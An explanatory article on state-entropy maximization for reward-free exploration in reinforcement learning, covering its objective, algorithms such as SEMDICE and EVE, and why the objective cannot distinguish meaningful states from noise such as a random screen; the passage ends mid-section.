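# State-entropy maximization in exploration, and why it is indifferent to what states mean

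## Exploring without a task

State-entropy maximization is a method of training an artificial agent to explore an environment before it is given a task. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent's score depends only on how evenly it spreads its time over the situations it can reach, so it gets no credit for winning a game or lifting an object. Researchers mostly use the method to prepare agents for later tasks. An agent that has already been nearly everywhere should learn a later task faster, and should find rewards that an agent starting from nothing would take very long to find.

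### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a loop. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation, such as the position on a game board, the joint angles of a robot, or the pixels on a screen. The agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as a reward now, where γ is slightly below 1. Textbooks call this set-up a Markov decision process.

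A designer normally writes the reward for one particular task, such as the score in a game. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) points out that agents mostly fail to learn when rewards are sparse, and that what they do learn hardly carries over to other tasks. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018), on which most later work on state entropy builds, opens by asking what an agent could usefully do with no reward at all. This requires only a small formal change. *SUN* (2026), a recent paper on exploration, uses the usual decision process without the reward.

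In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) split the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs through a number of episodes and records states, actions and transitions without any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records alone. Jin and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed grows roughly as S²A, for S states and A actions, compared with SA when the reward is known in advance. Preparing for any task therefore takes about S times as many episodes, even though the agent can ignore states that no policy could reach with more than a tiny probability.

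Experiments follow the same two phases. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm up to two million steps each without a task, then 100,000 steps to learn one, such as running or reaching for a corner. None of the eight methods implemented in the paper solved the benchmark.

Agents built on large language models have a version of the same problem. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi et al., 2026) tested such agents in three text-based environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. Each agent had 100 steps and was told only to explore, and was scored on how much it discovered of a prepared checklist of places, objects and usable actions. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the items on average, GPT-4.1 49.3%, and the small open model Qwen3-4B 28.5%. Training Qwen3-4B on tasks reduced its coverage to 18.8%. Alternating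 task training with a reward for coverage improved both exploration and task success. But this reward needs the checklist, so somebody has to decide beforehand what is worth finding. A large part of state entropy's appeal is that it needs no checklist.

### Where a policy spends its time

Scoring evenness requires a description of where the agent goes. The *visitation distribution*, d(s), is the share of time that a policy spends in each state s, so the shares add up to 1. Let d_t(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, set out the three usual ways of combining the steps:

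- The long-run distribution is the limit of d_t(s) as t grows without end. It describes where the agent settles, and the journey there drops out.
- The discounted distribution is (1 − γ) Σ γ^t d_t(s), summed over all t from 0. Early steps weigh most, and the factor in front makes the shares add up to 1.
- The episode average is (1/T) Σ d_t(s), summed over the T steps of an episode. Each of those steps counts equally and nothing after them counts at all.

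Hazan and colleagues use the discounted form. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) use the long-run form instead, because they think discounting is a poor fit for exploration. Discounting imposes a time horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, so a state that takes a thousand steps to reach gets almost no weight, however thoroughly the agent explores it afterwards.

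All three distributions are averages over many possible runs, so they can be even when individual runs are not. Mutti and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts between two rooms, with just enough steps to tour both. If it has no memory and flips a coin each time it stands in the middle, its visits are even when averaged over many episodes, but in some episodes it tours the left room twice and never enters the right one. An agent that remembers where it has been can cover both rooms every time. Mutti and colleagues therefore propose scoring each episode separately and averaging the scores. They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard).

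### Measuring evenness

Entropy turns a distribution into a single number for how evenly it spreads probability:

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\,\log d(s)$$

The quantity −log d(s) is large for a state the agent rarely visits and small for one it visits often. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the agent's time. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats).

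Take an agent that divides its time among four rooms. If each room gets a quarter, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the entropy is 2 bits. If one room gets 70% and the others 10% each, the favoured room contributes 0.7 × 0.515 ≈ 0.36 and the other three 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.33 apiece, for a total of about 1.36 bits. One way to read that figure is to raise 2 to its power: 2^1.36 is about 2.6, so the lopsided agent's visits are as spread out as those of an agent dividing its time equally among 2.6 rooms. An agent that never leaves one room scores 0. With n states the maximum is log n, and only a perfectly even distribution attains it. (Continuous quantities such as joint angles call for a counterpart, differential entropy, whose value depends on the coordinates.)

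State-entropy maximization means choosing the policy whose state-visitation distribution, d(s), has the highest entropy, which is the most even distribution that any policy can produce in that environment. The environment may make a perfectly even distribution impossible. If a hallway is the only way between two rooms, an agent that keeps using both rooms has to keep crossing the hallway, even if it already spends too much time there. Training typically rewards the agent with −log d(s) and recomputes that reward as the policy changes.

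### Random actions are not even visits

State entropy, H(d), the objective here, measures how evenly the agent's visits are spread across states. It is easy to confuse with action entropy (also "policy entropy"), the most common use of entropy in reinforcement learning. Action entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is in each state, H(π(·|s)), averaged over the states it visits. Designers add it to the reward to stop a policy from settling too early on one fixed routine.

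A long corridor shows how action entropy differs from state entropy. Suppose the corridor has 1,000 cells, and the agent starts at the left end and can only step left or right (a step into a wall leaves it where it is). One policy flips a fair coin at every step, so its action entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible with two actions. Another policy always steps right, so its action entropy is 0. After 1,000 steps, the coin-flipping agent is on average only about 25 cells from its start, because left and right steps mostly cancel, while the other agent has passed through the whole corridor. The coin-flipping agent would need about a million steps, on average, to first reach the far end.

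| Quantity, in bits | Coin-flipping | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 1 | 0 |
| State entropy, average over a 1,000-step episode | about 5.5 | about 10 |
| State entropy, discounted with γ = 0.99 | about 4.3 | about 8.1 |
| State entropy, long run | about 10 | 0 |

The ranking reverses in the last row, where time is unlimited. The coin-flipper's visits become exactly even across the corridor, while the agent that always steps right stays at the far wall forever. The claim that random actions explore badly is therefore about limited time, which is all an actual agent has. This reversal is also a reason to check which visitation distribution a paper uses before comparing its results with another's.

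Random actions do far worse in environments less forgiving than a corridor. Jin and colleagues note that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a rewarding corner. For example, if every wrong move sends the agent back to the start, it will make twenty correct two-way choices in a row about once in a million attempts. Islam, Ahmed and Precup (2019), in *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization*, similarly object that when rewards are sparse, action entropy produces a random walk and does not ensure that the agent will cover the states. The two kinds of entropy can even conflict. *An Intrinsically-Motivated Approach for Learning Highly Exploring and Fast Mixing Policies* (2019) warns that encouraging varied actions too strongly may lower the state entropy of the best available policy, which makes sense because reaching a remote state often takes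 a long run of unvaried steps.

In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a robot manipulation task with an ordinary task reward plus a bonus for either action entropy or state entropy, then placed an obstacle across the best path. Agents trained with the action-entropy bonus had learned small random variations around a single route, so one large obstacle could stop them. Agents trained with the state-entropy bonus had spread their movements over several good routes and often got past the obstacle.

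### Other rewards that need no task

State entropy is one of several *intrinsic rewards*, which a program computes from the agent's own experience rather than from a task. Aubret and colleagues adopt a definition from psychologically oriented work in the field, under which such a reward must depend on comparing pieces of information "independently of their semantics". The whole family is therefore indifferent to meaning by definition, although its members compare different things. A prediction-error reward is high where a model that the agent trains as it explores fails to predict the next state. An information-gain reward measures how much a new observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. A count bonus shrinks with every return to the same state; a common version is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits so far. The count bonus is the most similar to state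 entropy, since both favour rarely visited states, but it approaches zero as visits accumulate everywhere. The entropy objective does not fade in this way, because it scores the distribution of visits as a whole, regardless of what the agent has predicted or learned. It would keep an agent moving through an environment that it already knew perfectly.

A policy can spread its visits evenly across states without learning anything useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs an environment with three states in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment behaves and the others reveal nothing about it. Every policy that maximizes state entropy there (discounted, and judged in the worst case) picks an uninformative state at random, goes to it and stays. Each run therefore settles in a single state,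 and visits are even only when averaged over runs. This is optimal because the objective rewards only the evenness of visits, though few people would call it exploring.

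## The objective and the argument for it

Hazan and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\pi H(d_\pi)$$

where d_π is the visitation distribution of policy π. Maximizing it resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with −log d(s) as the reward, except that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a reward that stays put while the policy improves. Here the reward depends on the policy. Once the agent starts going to a neglected state, that state is no longer neglected and pays less. The algorithm that Hazan and colleagues propose deals with this by freezing the reward, solving an ordinary problem, and then computing the reward afresh.

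### The algorithm

The algorithm builds up a collection of policies, each with a weight. At the start of an episode the agent draws one policy according to the weights and follows it to the end. The collection begins with a single arbitrary policy, and each round then goes as follows:

1. Run the collection and estimate its visitation distribution d, for instance by counting visits.
2. Compute the gradient of the entropy, which says how fast entropy would rise if a little more time went to state s. It equals −log d(s) − 1. Use this as the reward and hold it fixed. (The −1 is the same in every state, so it makes no difference to what the agent should do.)
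3. Find a near-optimal policy for that reward, with any standard method.
4. Add the new policy to the collection with a small weight η, and multiply all the older weights by 1 − η.

Suppose an agent at a fork enters the left or right room and stays there. We ignore its brief time at the fork. The first policy always goes left. The right room then has d = 0, and −log 0 is infinite, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm. The best policy for the resulting reward is "always go right". With η = 0.2, the collection now splits its time 80–20 between left and right. The left room still gets more visits, so the next two rounds add "go right" again, and the split moves to 64–36 and then to 51–49. Left is still slightly ahead, so another round of "go right" overshoots to 41–59, and the next round adds "go left" and brings the split back to 53–47. A smaller η reduces the overshoot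 but needs more rounds.

Hazan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth objective, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the optimum does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth near d = 0, and the constant used to smooth it makes the number of rounds depend on the number of states again. In an unknown environment with S states and A actions, their bound on the number of episodes is roughly S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the last term by 64.

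*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) reduced the leading term to H²SA/ε² for episodes of H steps, so halving the error only quadruples it. The paper measures entropy over state-action pairs and adds up the entropies of the separate steps. Part of the reduction comes from running a single episode per round instead of estimating the whole distribution each time. The bound grows with S, whereas the number of episodes that Jin and colleagues found necessary to prepare for any reward grows with S². An agent can therefore learn to visit states evenly well before it has enough data to plan for any task.

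Hazan and colleagues tried the algorithm on a car in a valley, a pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot. In all three, entropy kept rising and passed that of an agent acting at random. To count visits, they divided the states into a grid. The robot's full state has 29 numbers, but its grid used only its position and five random combinations of the other numbers, so they measured coverage only of this reduced description.

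### Why the problem is easier in terms of visits

Replacing a collection of policies with a simpler single policy that averages their action probabilities can lose entropy. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state tree in which the agent turns left or right twice and ends on the left, in the middle or on the right. Left-then-right and right-then-left both lead to the middle.

Suppose one policy turns left first with probability 2/3, then chooses evenly on the left branch and always turns right on the right branch. A second policy is its mirror image. Each policy reaches the three endpoints equally often, for an entropy of 1.585 bits. If the agent averages their action probabilities, it reaches the two outer endpoints with probability 3/8 each and the middle one with probability 1/4, and the entropy falls to 1.561 bits. The endpoint probabilities change because the probability of each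 path is the product of the action probabilities along it, and averaging those before multiplying generally gives a different result from averaging the products. Entropy is therefore not a concave function of the action probabilities, and a method that adjusts them in small steps has no general guarantee of reaching the best policy.

The picture changes if the unknowns are the visits themselves. Let d(s,a) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Some policy can produce these shares exactly when none is negative and, for every state s,

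$$d(s) = \gamma \sum_{x,\,b} d(x,b)\,P(x \to s \mid b) + (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)$$

where d(s) is the sum of d(s,a) over all actions, P(x → s | b) is the probability that action b takes the agent from state x to state s, and d₀ is the starting distribution. The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side is what flows into s from the start and from other states. These equations are linear, so a weighted average of two achievable distributions is also achievable. Entropy is concave over this set, which means that it has no lesser peaks for a search to get stuck on. The policy can then be read off as π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s). Drawing one whole policy per episode, as the algorithm does, produces exactly the weighted average of the policies' distributions, which is why the collection works where averaging action probabilities fails. (None of this makes step 3 easy. With a neural network as the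 policy, finding a near-optimal policy for a given reward comes with no guarantee, and Hazan and colleagues simply assume a method that does it.)

The same geometry explains why the best policy is usually random. For a fixed reward, the total is a linear function of d, so it always reaches its maximum at some corner of the achievable set, and the corners belong to policies that never randomize. Entropy is usually highest away from the corners. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) gives an example with three states. At the middle state, one action rules out ever visiting the state on one side, and the other action rules out the state on the other side, so only an agent that randomizes there gives both sides a share of the visits.

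*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach et al., 2019) describes a two-state environment in which no fixed reward makes an agent visit both states equally. The best policy spends 91% of its time in state A if A gives more reward, and never leaves state B if B does. If both give the same reward, every policy is optimal, so the reward doesn't favour equal visits.

### A game against a forecaster

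State marginal matching is a generalization of the entropy objective. A designer names a target distribution p*(s), which expresses beliefs about the tasks to come, and the agent minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between its visits and the target:

$$D_{KL}(d\,\|\,p^*) = -H(d) - \sum_s d(s)\log p^*(s)$$

If the target distribution p* is uniform over N states, the term −Σ d(s) log p*(s) in the divergence is the constant log N, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing entropy. If p* is not uniform, the reward becomes log p*(s) − log d(s), which is positive for states the agent visits less often than p* specifies.

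Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues turn this into a zero-sum game between the policy and a density model, which predicts where the agent will be. The density model is rewarded for accurate predictions, and the policy is rewarded for reaching states to which the model assigned low probability. If each player responds only to the other's latest move, the game never settles. In a small grid world, the policy swung back and forth between the left and right halves. Responding to the average of all past moves stopped the swinging. Tiapkin and colleagues build their faster algorithm on a similar game.

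This opponent only forecasts the agent's visits and doesn't choose its later task. A better argument for exploring evenly would use an opponent who does. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) proved an equivalence of this kind for action entropy, with an adversary who picks the reward function. For state entropy, a simple search problem provides most of the argument.

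### Searching for a hidden goal

Suppose that the goal is one of N states, and that the agent has no idea which. Treat each look as an independent draw from d. A draw hits goal g with probability d(g), so finding it takes 1/d(g) draws on average. If all N states are equally likely to be the goal, the expected cost is

$$C(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_g \frac{1}{d(g)} \;\ge\; N$$

The inequality holds because the shares d(g) average 1/N, and the mean of the reciprocals of positive numbers is never smaller than the reciprocal of their mean. The two are equal only when all the shares are the same. An agent that visits four rooms evenly needs 4 draws. One that spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others needs (1.43 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 ≈ 7.9. An adversary who knows the agent's habits would hide the goal in one of the 10% rooms, where the agent needs 10 draws to find it. Even visits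 also minimize this worst case, since any other distribution makes it larger than N.

Successive states in a real episode are not independent draws, so Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues prove only an upper bound. The chance of passing through the goal at some point in an episode is at least the chance of being there at a randomly chosen step, so the expected number of episodes is at most 1/d(g). Visiting states evenly therefore minimizes an upper bound on the search time, and the actual search can be much shorter. For example, an agent that can go through N states without repeats finds the goal after checking (N + 1)/2 of them on average.

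The same distribution is best by both entropy and search cost, but the two measures can rank other distributions differently. An agent that divides its time equally among three of the four rooms and never enters the fourth has a higher entropy than the 70–10–10–10 agent (1.58 bits compared with 1.36), but its expected search cost is infinite. Entropy penalizes a missed state surprisingly little. Hazan and colleagues mention an alternative, the divergence with its two arguments swapped, D_KL(even ‖ d), which becomes infinite if the agent misses a state. They expected it to push harder towards full coverage and used it in their experiments.

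If the designer knows something about where the goal is, visiting all states equally often is no longer best. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues show that the optimal frequency of visits to a state is proportional to the square root of the probability that the goal is there. Suppose one of the four rooms is nine times as likely to contain the goal as each of the others. The agent should visit it three times as often, which reduces the expected number of draws needed to find the goal from 4 to 3. Visiting it nine times as often would bring the number back to 4, the same as with even visits. A little knowledge of the goal's location therefore justifies only a small departure from even visits, which supports the entropy objective as a default.

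Lee, Sun and Abbeel give a version of the argument for arbitrary rewards, drawing on earlier work by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine. After pre-training, an adversary picks the reward and the agent adapts. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses plus the divergence between its new state distribution and its pre-trained one, d. The best d minimizes the largest divergence to any distribution the agent may later need. If the agent later needs to stay in a single state g, the divergence is −log d(g). When g could be any of the N states, only visiting them all equally often during pre-training keeps the largest divergence down to log N.

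This last step requires that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. Suppose the agent can choose between a quiet room, which counts as one state, and a room with a randomly flickering lamp, which counts as two (lamp on and lamp off), but cannot control the lamp. Entropy is highest when the agent spends a third of its time in the quiet room and two thirds in the other. But the worst-case divergence is lowest, at 1 bit, when the agent splits its time equally between the rooms; the entropy-maximizing split gives 1.58 bits. When the agent cannot control some of the variation, preparing for the worst reward and maximizing state entropy can call for different behaviour.

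### Equally likely, as listed

The search argument assumes that every state on the list is equally likely to be the goal. Defenders of the objective reasonably reply that an agent that knows nothing about its future task still needs a prior. They argue that a prior without knowledge must be uniform over something, and that favouring some states would mean claiming knowledge that nobody has. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues likewise use a uniform target when there is no prior information, but they let designers replace it. For example, a roboticist might give dangerous states a low target probability whatever the task.

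The reply shows that even visits are best for a given list of states, but it doesn't determine what should be on the list. A designer who lists a kitchen as one state and a hallway as fifty has assumed, quite possibly without meaning to, that the goal is fifty times as likely to be in the hallway. The adversary is limited by the same list, since it can only hide goals in places that the list distinguishes.

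The robot experiments in the same paper show how much this choice relies on designers' knowledge of the task. A three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a knob, with a target that was uniform over the knob's angles and did not require the finger positions to spread out. On the real hand, this policy turned the knob further in both directions than a policy trained for action entropy. In a simulation, an arm pushed a block around a table, with a target that favoured keeping the block on the table, keeping the arm near it and moving gently. When the agent then had to push the block to an unknown position, its success rate was 20% higher than that of the next best method, and it needed only a quarter as many episodes to match a prediction-error method. These results support even coverage of variables that people picked because the tasks depended on them, but they are weaker evidence for even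 coverage of whatever a robot's sensors happen to report.

The argument also covers only tasks where success means getting to a place, but sometimes the agent needs to find out how its environment works. In the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, an observer who sees a run of an entropy-maximizing policy can guess the unknown fact no better than by flipping a coin, whatever the discount factor, even though a single informative action would reveal it.

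### One episode at a time

When an agent is searching for a goal, the current episode is usually what matters, which is a reason to prefer the single-episode score of Mutti and colleagues. Because entropy is concave, the average of these scores over episodes cannot exceed the entropy of the state-visit distribution averaged over the same episodes.

Their two-room example shows the size of the gap. If each room counts as one state, the coin-flipping agent's visits have an entropy of 1 bit when averaged over episodes. But the entropy within an episode is 0 half the time, so it averages 0.5 bits, while the agent with memory gets 1 bit in every episode. If the goal is in one of the rooms, the agent with memory never misses it, but the coin-flipper misses it in a quarter of its episodes.

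Hazan and colleagues showed that memory is unnecessary when the objective depends only on the visitation distribution averaged over episodes, because for any policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same distribution. The memoryless policy matches that average by randomizing, which can make individual episodes cover the states less evenly. Mutti and colleagues prove that when each episode is scored separately, some deterministic policy with memory is optimal, and a memoryless policy falls short wherever it has to randomize. Both results hold because they concern different objectives.

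Finding a policy with memory takes more computation. With S states and T steps there are about S^T histories to consider, or 59,049 for three states and ten steps. Mutti and colleagues solved two problems of about this size exactly, and in both the policy with memory scored higher. They suggest several approximations that take less computation, such as remembering only the last few states or using a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. How much a short memory helps depends on the environment. In one of their two problems, remembering two states is enough for a perfect score, while in the other any memory shorter than the whole episode lowers the score.

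### How researchers optimize it now

Most methods for large environments still reward the agent with an estimate of −log d(s), which they usually compute from distances between visited states. To reduce the amount of new experience they need, they reuse old data from a replay buffer, which stores everything the agent has seen. Lee, Sun and Abbeel point out that this estimates the wrong entropy, because the buffer contains visits by many earlier policies. An agent that spends a long time on the left and then a long time on the right fills its buffer evenly, even though none of its policies explored evenly.

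Their method, SEMDICE, optimizes the visits d(s,a) directly, with the flow equations above as constraints. It maximizes the entropy of d minus a penalty for straying too far from the recorded data. Solving this problem directly would require the transition probabilities, which the agent does not have. Lee, Sun and Abbeel therefore introduce a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint and rewrite the problem as a convex minimization over the multipliers, whose terms can be estimated from recorded steps. The solution gives the ratio between how often the agent should take each action in each state and how often that happens in the data, and a final step fits a policy to these ratios. The practical version uses neural networks, and it is slightly biased when the environment is random, because it uses one recorded next state in place of an average over possible next states. They leave a proof that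 it converges for future work.

In 100 randomly generated environments with 20 states each, SEMDICE was the only method in the main comparison to converge to the best policy. One rival filled its buffer almost uniformly, but its policy visited states much less evenly, as the criticism predicts. A method that used only fresh data could also converge to the best policy, but it needed about 100 times as many samples. On the robot benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, SEMDICE reached the highest estimated state entropy, or close to it, on all three robots. It also learned the later tasks faster than the other entropy-based methods and the prediction-based ones.

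However, CIC, a method that learns a set of distinguishable skills, adapted to the tasks better than SEMDICE did. Lee, Sun and Abbeel suspect that CIC's advantage comes from its learned representation, and they expect SEMDICE to improve with a similar one. If they are right, how states are described now matters more than increasing entropy further.

EVE (short for eigenvector-based exploration), which Adamczyk and colleagues published in March 2026, does away with estimating visits from experience. It maximizes the long-run entropy over pairs of states and actions. For a fixed reward, and with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, earlier work had shown that two eigenvectors of a suitably weighted transition matrix determine both the best policy and its visitation distribution. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks.) Adamczyk and colleagues set the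 reward to minus the logarithm of that same distribution, which leaves a single equation to solve. In its simplest form it reads

$$q(s,a) = \tfrac12 \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{q(s',a')}\big] - \tfrac12 \log \sum_{\bar s,\bar a} P(s,a\mid \bar s,\bar a)\,e^{-q(\bar s,\bar a)}$$

where q scores each pair and higher-scoring actions become more likely. The first term looks ahead to the pairs that can come next, and the second looks back to the pairs that could have come before. Repeating the update provably converges to a unique solution. Making each solution the reference policy for the next round then gets rid of the penalty.

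In a grid world where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start, EVE came close to the maximum possible entropy. It got closer than the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, in fewer updates, and without the oscillations that the other methods needed extra tuning to suppress. But EVE used the complete transition matrix, including what leads into each state, and its current version requires a deterministic environment. So far it is a faster solution for small, fully known environments, and it has not been tested on anything like SEMDICE's robots.

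Adamczyk and colleagues also write that EVE is not well suited to environments with a noisy screen, a source of unpredictable images, because it is designed to maximize entropy. More computing power would not remove this limitation. For such environments, they suggest a reward based on information instead.

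## Why the objective cannot tell meaningful states from meaningless ones

Noisy screens attract entropy-maximizing agents because entropy depends only on how often the agent is in each state, not on whether the state is useful to anyone.

### Renaming the states changes nothing

Entropy, −Σ d(s) log d(s), depends only on the list of probabilities. If two states swap names, the sum has the same terms in a different order. An agent that spends 70% of its time in the kitchen and 10% in each of three other rooms scores 1.36 bits, and it would score the same if it spent that 70% in a broom cupboard instead of the kitchen.

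An entropy-maximizing agent may still visit some states more than others, like the hallway that it has to keep crossing. But such differences come entirely from how the agent can get into and out of each state. If two rooms swapped contents that had no effect on how the agent moves, its visits would stay exactly as they were. (The invariance covers only renaming. Listing the kitchen as two states, light on and light off, does change the score, and for continuous quantities so does a change of coordinates.)

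Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, developed entropy as a measure for communication systems such as telegraph lines. He deliberately set aside what messages mean, because a line has to work for whichever message somebody later picks from the set of possible ones. Weaver, in his introduction to the theory, concluded that a meaningful message and a piece of nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

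The argument for exploring without a task has the same form, with an unknown task in place of an unknown message. But on a telegraph line, the sender has already chosen a message that means something to the recipient, and entropy only measures how much capacity the line needs. State-entropy maximization trains an agent to increase the entropy of the states it visits, which is like asking the sender to write messages with more entropy.

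Shannon's paper contains samples of what a sender might write if paid according to entropy. He generated them from the 26 letters and the space. In the first, which begins "XFOML", every character is equally likely and independent of the one before, which gives the highest possible entropy, log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits per character. He then added the frequencies of English letters, of pairs and triples of letters, and of whole words. Each addition made the text look more like English and lowered its entropy per character.

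Researchers on exploration also chose this indifference deliberately. Aubret and colleagues take their definition of intrinsic rewards from Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, which excludes any measure that depends on what a sensor channel represents, such as energy, temperature or colour. By this definition, looking for surprising situations is intrinsically motivated, but looking for food is not. One reward that Oudeyer and Kaplan list is C·(1 − P), where P is the probability of the observed event and C is a constant. It has no logarithm, but like the entropy reward it is larger for rarer events, whatever the events are.

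However, Oudeyer and Kaplan allow the comparison to use only some of the robot's channels. Someone has to choose them, usually a person who knows what they measure. The description of states can therefore reflect what the channels mean before the formula is applied.

### What matters and what does not

Suppose that somebody wants the agent to find a key that is in one of 100 rooms. For this purpose a state has a part that matters, S, which is the room, and a part that does not, N, which is everything else that varies. The probability of a combination is d(s,n) = d(s) · d(n|s). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives the chain rule for entropy:

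$$H(S,N) = H(S) + \sum_s d(s)\,H(N\mid s)$$

The first term measures how evenly the agent covers the rooms. The second is the average amount of meaningless variation in a room, weighted by the time the agent spends in each. The two terms have equal weight, so an agent can lose one nat of coverage, gain one nat of meaningless variation, and keep the same score.

The split between S and N depends on the purpose. If the rooms contain screens and somebody wants a catalogue of the images, the images belong to S. The formula for H(S,N) is the same however the state is split, so it can't be used to choose the split.

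How far will the agent go in trading coverage for variation? Assume for simplicity that it can choose its time shares freely, with no travel time between rooms, and that it has no influence on how much N varies in each room. Shifting a little time to room s then changes the score at the rate −log d(s) − 1 + H(N|s). At the optimum this rate is the same for every room, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving time from a room with a low rate to one with a high rate. It follows that

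$$d^*(s) = \frac{e^{H(N\mid s)}}{\sum_{r} e^{H(N\mid r)}}$$

with entropies in nats. The quantity e^{H(N|s)} is the effective number of variants of room s. It equals the actual number if all of them are equally likely. The agent therefore gives each room time in proportion to how many variants the room has, and the highest possible score is the logarithm of the total number of variants.

### A room with a screen

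Suppose 99 of the 100 rooms never change, and the last has a screen that shows one of 1,000 equally likely images at each step. The state records the room and, in the room with the screen, the current image, so there are 99 + 1,000 = 1,099 states. State entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in each state, so the optimal agent spends 91% of its time in the room with the screen and 0.09% in each of the others.

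| Policy | Entropy from rooms (nats) | Entropy from images (nats) | Total (nats) | Average looks needed to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even tour of all 100 rooms | 4.61 | 0.07 | 4.67 | 100 |
| Entropy maximum | 0.72 | 6.29 | 7.00 | 1,088 |
| Stands at the screen forever | 0 | 6.91 | 6.91 | infinite |

The entropy maximum has about eleven times the search cost of an even tour (last column, using the measure from the previous section). Its coverage of the rooms is 0.72 nats, about what an agent would get by dividing its time evenly between two of them.

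A perfect entropy maximizer still visits every plain room. But an agent that only watched the screen would lose just 0.09 nats, a little over 1% of the best score, while one that toured the rooms evenly would lose a third of that score.

Even with a small screen, standing in front of it can yield higher state entropy than the even tour. This takes only about 105 images, and seven black-and-white pixels can show 128. With an eight-by-eight grid of such pixels, an agent at the optimum spends about five parts in 10¹⁸ of its time in the 99 plain rooms combined, which is less than a single step in any training run.

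A *superstimulus* is an input that scores higher on an objective than anything the designer wanted the objective to pick out. Biologists use the word for things like an oversized dummy egg that a bird sits on instead of its own. If the designer wanted the agent to cover the rooms, the screen is a superstimulus for state entropy, because perfect coverage scores at most 4.67 nats here and the screen can score higher.

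There really are 1,099 states, so a defender of the objective could argue that the agent is right to visit them all equally often. That defense rests on the same assumption as the list with fifty hallway states, that every state is equally likely to be the goal. Under this assumption, 91% of the possible tasks would be about catching a particular image on the television screen, and hardly anyone putting a robot in the building would expect that.

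Scoring each episode separately, as Mutti and colleagues propose, helps only when episodes are short. An episode of T steps contains at most T different states, so its entropy cannot exceed log T. If the agent can enter a new room at every step, it can visit all 100 rooms once in 100 steps and score 4.61 nats, slightly more than the about 4.54 it would get from watching the screen, where a few images come up twice. In 1,000 steps, it has to revisit rooms. Touring them all ten times scores 4.63 nats, while watching the screen scores about 6.33.

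### Twenty idle switches

State entropy doesn't require randomness like that of the images on the screen, though much of the discussion of noisy screens is about randomness. Shannon notes that adding a two-position relay to a group doubles the group's number of possible states, so N relays can store N bits. Twenty two-position switches therefore have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings.

Suppose these switches are on a panel in a building with 10,000 locations and control nothing, and the state records the agent's location and the position of every switch. An agent that stays at the panel and spends equal time in each of the 2²⁰ combined settings scores 20 bits. An agent that leaves the switches alone and spends equal time in each of the 10,000 locations scores log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. The agent can predict and control everything at the panel, so a prediction-error reward would soon fade there,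 but the entropy objective would continue to reward the agent.

An agent that covered all combinations of location and setting evenly would score 33.3 bits, and would also cover the locations evenly. But a single pass through every combination takes more than ten billion steps. In a shorter episode the agent has to choose what to vary, and the score gives it no reason to vary its location rather than the settings. It can go through all the settings without a repeat by flipping one switch at a time in the right order. If each episode is scored separately, standing at the panel and doing this is optimal for any episode of up to 1,048,576 steps, because no behaviour can do better than reaching a new state at every step. In an episode of 10,000 steps, flipping switches this way and entering each location once both score 13.3 bits.

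Real robots have many such switches. A jointed arm, for example, can take an enormous number of postures while the robot's base stays still. These postures are meaningless variation to someone who wants a map of the building, but they may be the only part of the state worth exploring for someone who wants the robot to pick things up.

### Everywhere, in one place or on demand

Meaningless variation does not always distract the agent. It depends on where the variation occurs and what triggers it.

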